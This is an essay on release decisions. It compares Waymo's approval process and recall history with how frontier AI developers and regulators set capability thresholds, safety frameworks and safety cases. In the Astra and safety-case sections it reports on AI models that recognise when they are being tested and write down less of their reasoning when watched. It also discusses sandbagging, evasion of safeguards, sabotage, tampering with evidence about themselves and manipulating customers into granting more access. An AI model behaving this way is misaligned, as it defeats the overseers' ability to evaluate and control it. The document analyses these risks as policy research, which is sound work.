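3. **The safety board.** It approves or changes the recommended targets, decides on the release and sets its conditions.

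Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation. Other reviews check whether the company can support the release in service and respond to incidents. A separate team, led by certified safety experts who did not develop or run the methods, documents and challenges the whole process in a safety case. Another internal reviewer then checks that team's work for bias.

No criterion formally outranks another, and failing one does not automatically block a release. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable. But a single event can block an entire release or restrict one already in service, and they report that both have happened. Criteria can still differ in weight in practice, because Waymo often uses a new one only for information until it has been validated.

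This flexibility avoids the absurd results that rigid gates can give, but it requires the steering committee to combine twelve reports by judgement. In the studies Dawes collected, people did worse at this kind of task than simple sums did. The committee also gets little feedback on its judgement because serious crashes are so rare.

### Approval with conditions

The board decides how Waymo will deploy the software as well as whether it will. It can restrict the driving conditions, for example by excluding dense fog. It can also release the software gradually, cap the total mileage and divide the miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one.

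Expansion to new places follows similar steps. In July 2026, Waymo announced that driverless rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would initially be for employees only. In Dallas, it began offering rides to people on an interest list in February and opened to everyone in August, after nearly 150,000 people on the list had ridden. Driverless testing on the city's freeways was to be the last step before the public could ride on them.

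A mileage cap limits expected harm, which equals the harm rate multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new release causes 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, and a 10% chance that an undiscovered fault raises this to 0.5. The expected rate is 0.068 serious crashes per million miles.

| Mileage cap | Expected serious crashes without the fault | With the fault | Weighted average |
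|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.04 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 20 million | 0.4 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 million | 2 | 50 | 6.8 |

The cap limits the damage even though nobody knows which rate is true. If the first 2 million miles pass without a serious crash, the chance that the release has the fault drops from 10% to about 4%, because a faulty release would avoid a serious crash over that distance only 37% of the time. This supports a larger cap, but a faulty release would still cause about 10 serious crashes in the next 20 million miles. Waymo therefore needs warning signs that appear sooner than serious crashes, such as near misses.

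Dividing the miles among cities helps in the same way. If the fault could matter only in a new city, and that city gets a tenth of the first 2 million miles, the expected number of serious crashes with the fault drops from 1 to about 0.14.

A cap on total miles is much less useful when the danger comes from a rare combination of conditions, such as a freeway with a lane closed for roadworks, because the cars could encounter that combination many times while staying far below the cap. Restricting the conditions in which the cars may drive works better in that case.

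### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
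| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row amounts to about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, chance could noticeably affect the estimate, but if the human rate is right, the reduction is still about 85% to 99%.

The figures for human drivers come from police reports. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for all injuries because about a third of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. It doesn't raise the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything understates its advantage. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

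The comparison has other limits that matter more for approval. It excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and Waymo has driven too few miles overall to judge deaths separately. For fatal crashes, Waymo points to simulations based on real ones in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

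The figures also combine results from every software version to date. They are strong evidence that the service has prevented injuries on city streets, but a dangerous new release could go months without noticeably changing the average. Waymo says that the data are a check after the fact, and that it relies on its approval process and safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

### Problems the process missed

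Waymo's recalls and the official investigations of 2025 and 2026 are a better test of that process. The filings don't name the criterion that failed, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Date of events | Problem | Criterion that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2025 | Cars stopped for school buses, then drove on too soon | Road rules |
| January 2026 | A car hit a child in Santa Monica | Collision avoidance; vulnerable road users |
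| April 2026 | A car slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | High severity assessment |
| April to November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Road rules; later, risk management |
| Recall in November 2026 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Road rules |

#### School buses

The school bus problem came from an interaction between old and new parts of Waymo's software. Waymo described it in a filing with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With both in place, the software could classify a car that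 had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

Waymo's gradual rollout did not reveal the problem before broad deployment, and the first known event came about a week after it, on 22 September. Field monitoring found that event, but Waymo did not start installing a fix until 5 November, more than six weeks later. On 24 November, NHTSA wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked whether it had.

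Waymo had tested the fix before installing it. But in November 2026, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it was installed. No collisions had occurred by the time Waymo filed the recall.

#### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway problem followed a similar course. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), records six cases in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Some of the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving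 again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo has also suspended driverless freeway service in other states. Its second freeway recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

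Nobody was hurt in these freeway incidents. The DMV in effect applied a gate, since the cars' good record elsewhere could not make up for repeated entry into places where people were working. That seems right, because the published crash comparison leaves out freeways. In April, Waymo failed to foresee a common hazard. The later incidents are harder to excuse, because Waymo knew about the problem and twice judged its corrections good enough to resume.

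#### Other incidents

Waymo's cars could detect flooding but responded badly to it. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept driving. Waymo restricted driving the same day in places where such floods were likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It acted much faster than it had after the school bus incidents, and the restriction is an example of limiting driving conditions to control a risk before a permanent fix exists. But the restriction may have been too narrow, as CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

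The hand signal recall followed a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Tests in which the officer stayed visible would not have revealed this problem.

The Santa Monica collision may not have been a failure of approval. The child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle, and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, according to Waymo's statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo says an attentive human would have hit the child harder. If so, the collision would count in the software's favour under the collision avoidance criterion. But that comparison starts when the child appears, so it doesn't address whether the car should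 have been going more slowly near a school. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating.

CBS News also mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. The criterion on impeded progress covers stranded cars, but it relies largely on average rates. One car stopping on each of 100 days gives the same average as 100 cars stopping on one day, although only the second could block streets across a city. Stoppages with a shared cause therefore need their own limit.

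### Can outsiders check the judgement?

Waymo publishes its release criteria but not the targets for meeting them. In Favarò and colleagues' description of the high severity criterion, even the frequency that decides which scenarios get priority appears only as "X%". Waymo's experts set the targets, and its managers decide whether a release meets them. An outsider therefore can't tell how strict the targets are, whether a release missed any of them, or, if so, how the board justified approving it. This is also true of the freeway releases.

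Part of Waymo's reply is that numbers would be premature. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. They add that other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of its targets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* calls the account the most detailed that any driverless car company has given of its safety processes. Waymo also lets anyone download its crash and mileage data, which *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurance industry research institute IIHS, confirms is unusual. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and others don't volunteer their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

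This openness about results is valuable, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the approvals. Waymo could largely answer that criticism without waiting for an industry standard. Before each release, it could give a regulator its predicted rates and targets for each criterion, and the regulator would later compare them with what happened. That would show whether the board's judgement is reliable while keeping commercially sensitive details private.

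Other developers have not solved the problem either. Favarò and colleagues note that the driverless truck company Aurora has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and that another developer, Gatik, has committed to having its safety determination validated, but they say none of the earlier work specified how to turn such evidence into a decision. SOTIF, an industry standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, allows either qualitative or quantitative acceptance criteria, which is compatible with Waymo's approach. A car company can therefore follow the standard without stating a numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion.

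## How do developers and regulators of general-purpose AI models decide?

Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly judge one danger at a time. They test whether a model has reached a worrying level of ability in a field such as hacking or biology, and if it has, they add safeguards before release. This partly accounts for how ability and safeguards combine within a field. Across fields, senior staff use their judgement to weigh the results, as senior staff at Waymo do, but with much less data on actual harm. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a regulator's approval before release, although EU law lets the European Commission act against a model afterwards.

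### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer must take further action, such as adding a safeguard. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the harm itself. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung draw this distinction in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), where "frontier" means the most capable models. One of their examples of a risk threshold is that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

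A developer can derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold. In this invented example, the limit is an added risk of 0.1% a year.

| Score on hacking tests | Added yearly chance of a serious attack | The same, with a filter that cuts the risk by nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 2% | 0.2% |

A model that scores 40% can be deployed without the filter. One that scores 60% needs it, and one that scores 80% is too dangerous even with it. So the developer could require the filter above 40% and a stronger safeguard above 60%.

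Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Their reason is that estimates of risk are still unreliable, and the quantitative models of cyberattacks described earlier show how unreliable. However, a capability threshold is only as good as the assumptions behind it. If the developer later gives the model internet access, every risk in the table may rise while the test score stays the same.

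*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the ideal rule as a pair of thresholds, where if a risk indicator reaches one level, a control indicator must reach another. Such a pair is better than separate limits on capability and safeguards because it limits the combination of the two.

### Four companies' rules

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The four below come from the developers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the July 2026 version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* from February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025 and added another set of capability levels in April 2026.

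| Developer | Main dangers assessed | What holds back a release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No automatic block; the company must explain why the benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards | Company leaders, advised by a safety group |
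| Google DeepMind | Misuse, automated AI research, loss of control | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | A company governance body |
| Meta | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack | Senior managers |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds in each field. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

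Within a field, OpenAI assesses risk factors jointly by estimating how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. But some factors fall outside its thresholds. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and the evasion of safeguards as "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. Any of these could make skill at hacking more dangerous. No threshold covers the combination of hacking skill just below High and an ability to hide what the model can do.

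"Sufficiently" also has no numerical definition. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

OpenAI had to apply these rules to its Astra model in August 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out after early tests that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI took these steps before it had proof that Astra was Critical, which is sensible while tests are still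 running.

If Rodriguez's account in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* is right, the later decision to release Astra is harder to defend. Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe. Doubt about Astra's capabilities had led to extra precautions, but OpenAI released the model despite this doubt about its behaviour. OpenAI did halt the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

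#### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy contains the clearest example of a joint threshold. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. A system meets it when these factors together make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The same model could therefore meet the threshold when used inside an AI company but not when used in a customer's word processor.

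Another threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. One way to reach it is for progress to become, plausibly because of automation, twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means it grows 81-fold, because two years of growth happen in one.

This threshold may already be close. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that the evaluator METR spent almost three months inside the company. METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. The range spans the threshold, and well-specified tasks are only part of overall capability. A developer that waited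 for a clear result could be well past the threshold by the time it got one.

Unlike the other companies in the table, Anthropic commits to assessing overall risk and explaining why the benefits justify the risks. But its policy has no formula or limit for overall risk, which fits Ziosi and colleagues' finding that companies often leave the criteria for overall risk implicit or have none. Anthropic publishes the overall assessment in reports every three to six months, so it may release a new model between reports. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of it.

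#### When rivals count

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how a rewrite of the policy in February 2026 departed from that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It also says this situation "has not yet arisen".

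Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

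OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Developers can reasonably ask how much a release adds to existing risk. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help to anyone, withholding a second one prevents less harm. But small additions accumulate. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the total risk by 10%, which each regards as minor, the total becomes 2.6 times what it was. Nuclear operators have to track the cumulative effect of their changes for this reason, but no one does that for AI developers as a group. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees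 its public mission must approve a risk report if a comparison with existing risk played a major part in the decision.

### How the frameworks compare with other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks in 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

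| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still new. If so, the companies could improve fastest in governance, which determines who decides whether to deploy.

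The companies' frameworks have several weaknesses that directly affect the go/no-go decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, the amount of risk they will accept. Many thresholds rely on words like "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Most companies say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, so their frameworks do little about unknown failure modes.

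The scores measure whether a company has written down each commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. The study also shares three authors with the framework it uses as a benchmark. Because the overall percentage is an aggregate, a company could make up for a missing pause rule with good marks on transparency, so the individual findings are more useful than the ranking. Since the study, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, adding the overall risk assessment but dropping the firm promise to pause.

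### What the EU and California require

The EU's Code of Practice fills some of these gaps on paper. Besides setting tiers of capability as acceptance criteria, developers who sign it must leave a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out everything the model can do.
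- The safeguards may work less well than expected, for example because users find ways around them.

Suppose a tier begins at 60% on a test and a new model scores 52%. If better prompts and tools have raised earlier models' scores by up to 10 points after release, the developer should treat the tier as reached. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so another developer could allow 5 points and treat the same model as below the tier.

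A developer that decides to proceed must send a written report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders had a say. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is perhaps the most useful requirement, because the developer must say in advance what would change its mind.

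The Code is still voluntary in late 2026, but the AI Act, the law behind it, has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in July 2025, so it is bound by the same law but has no agreed way to show that it complies.

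California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to promise little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53 alongside its main policy, and worries that any developer could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously.

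US federal law may go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, training or internal use. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic had promoted was much narrower, according to Tech Trenches. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill specified how large the harm had to be but not how probable, so the judge would have had to decide that.

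### Looking at the setting as well as the model

Capability thresholds start from the model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, start from where and how people use it, because they think nobody yet understands well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. They consider three factors together:

- **Deployment context:** the task and the environment, such as a military system or an office.
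- **Affordances:** what the system could use to affect the world, such as an internet connection.
- **Permissions:** what it may do with those things without asking.

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI agent to plan repairs. Power supply is critical infrastructure, so the context is high-stakes, and the company should ask how one failure could spread to connected systems. It should then ask whether the agent needs a link to the equipment that controls the grid. If the agent only writes repair schedules, it can work from a daily copy of the data without the link. If it does need the link, the company should list everything the agent could do through it, including cutting power to a city, and allow only the actions the task requires.

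The agent can directly cause a blackout only if it is connected to the real grid and can switch off equipment. The company can therefore remove this danger by keeping the agent in a simulation or by giving it read-only access, whichever it can more easily accept, without needing to know exactly how capable the model is.

Stix and colleagues also call for policies on which deployments are acceptable. Such a policy could act as a gate, ruling out a use such as unsupervised control of weapons whatever its benefits. But they recommend setting a system's permissions by weighing the benefits of giving it more freedom against the risks of less human oversight, which allows a trade-off even in a high-stakes setting.

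Developers and regulators could be more cautious about some kinds of failure than others. The playbook sorts losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to contain. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can eventually be contained, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, as human extinction would be. Trade-offs are reasonable for deviations and very hard to justify for strict losses of control. The boundaries are approximate, because the playbook bases them on 12 scenarios from the literature, plotted on arbitrary scales with economic damage standing in for severity.

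The approach suits a company that installs one agent for one purpose. It is much harder to use for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may have millions of customers choosing their own tools and permissions. Customers have a commercial reason to grant more access over time, and Stix and colleagues warn that a more advanced system might manipulate them into doing so. A developer could still set limits for all its customers, for example by refusing to connect its agents to industrial control systems without a separate review.

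### Can a safety case cover risks that nobody can model?

For a risk such as sabotage by the model itself, there is no accident record and no agreed way to calculate a probability. Many developers and researchers therefore favour arguing from evidence in a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three main kinds of argument:

1. **Inability:** the model cannot do the harmful thing.
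2. **Control:** it might be able to, but the safeguards would stop it.
3. **Alignment:** it is unlikely to try.

The arguments become harder to support in that order. Developers can test inability fairly directly, as long as the tests bring out the model's full abilities. But as models improve, the inability argument stops holding, and developers have to argue from control or alignment instead. Anthropic expects this shift and warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Analysts would then have to consider whether the model had tampered with the evidence about itself. Astra's ability to recognise tests is an early form of this problem.

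A safety case still has advantages. Like the rule in aviation, it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It can also bring together evidence that has no common unit, such as test results, limits on access and monitoring reports. And because the argument is written down, a critic can challenge it one step at a time.

The objection to safety cases is that a written argument is easy to produce and hard to judge. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. The review found that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. AI developers have to make their case for models that are a few months old, without the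 decades of experience that engineers had with the Nimrod.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that safety cases should set the pace of AI development at present. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that, given the state of risk assessment, decisions to block a model will inevitably involve contested judgements. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Dario Amodei is open to such limits but favours blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

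Regulators could enforce a limit on computing power without deciding whether a particular model is safe, but the limit would slow careful and careless developers alike. It also wouldn't settle whether to release a finished model. Lifland accepts that the government should be able to block releases, arguing that this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

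A safety case can be good evidence about misuse, because outsiders can try to break the safeguards and count how often they succeed. A safety case about sabotage by a very capable model is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind the decision than for showing that they are true. It should not be enough to justify release unless someone independent has the power to reject it. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate.

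### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It did so because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Amodei wrote (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and has already delayed some launches.

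The same essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes two other delays that press reports sometimes confuse with this one. Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular security or safety risk.

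The reason for the release pause is that capability and safeguards interact. Suppose people make a million dangerous requests and the filter misses 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 get through. If the model's help leads to a usable attack 1 time in 100, the result is 10 attacks. If a more capable model's help leads to a usable attack 1 time in 5, the same filter allows 200. To keep the number at 10, the filter would have to miss only 1 request in 20,000. A filter that was good enough for the last model may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one.

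By that reasoning, the pause was the right decision. But it would have been hard to predict from Anthropic's published rules. The policy in force in July commits the company to keep its protections at least as strong as before, but not to strengthen them as its models become more capable. Anthropic used its own judgement in deciding to pause, and it could end the pause in the same way.

Tech Trenches makes the main criticism, arguing that no outsider can audit Anthropic's delays because the company chooses the dates and decides when its own work is good enough. The post is mostly about the training delay, but the point applies equally to the filters. In the passage announcing the pause, Amodei gives no figure for the standard the filters have to meet.

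Tech Trenches also finds the timing of the delays suspicious. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, listed on the stock market on 19 November and announced the delays 11 days later, so the products that mattered for that quarter's sales had arrived on schedule. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this. But there is evidence that Anthropic will make larger sacrifices. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model for four months, which he thinks probably gave up much of a lead over competitors.

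Other critics think the measures are too small. Lifland estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. That estimate doesn't cover the release pause, which is meant to prevent misuse. But a release pause does little about risks inside the company, where staff may keep using the unreleased model. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Amodei promises to stop if AI cannot be built safely, but doesn't explain how Anthropic would find that out.

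Anthropic could use outside evaluators to answer the complaint about auditing. Johnson reports that the company has given evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. Mowshowitz says the access falls short of that in practice, but it might still be enough for this purpose. Anthropic could tell the evaluators now what miss rate the filters must meet at each level of capability and, before general release resumes, let them publish whether the filters have met it.
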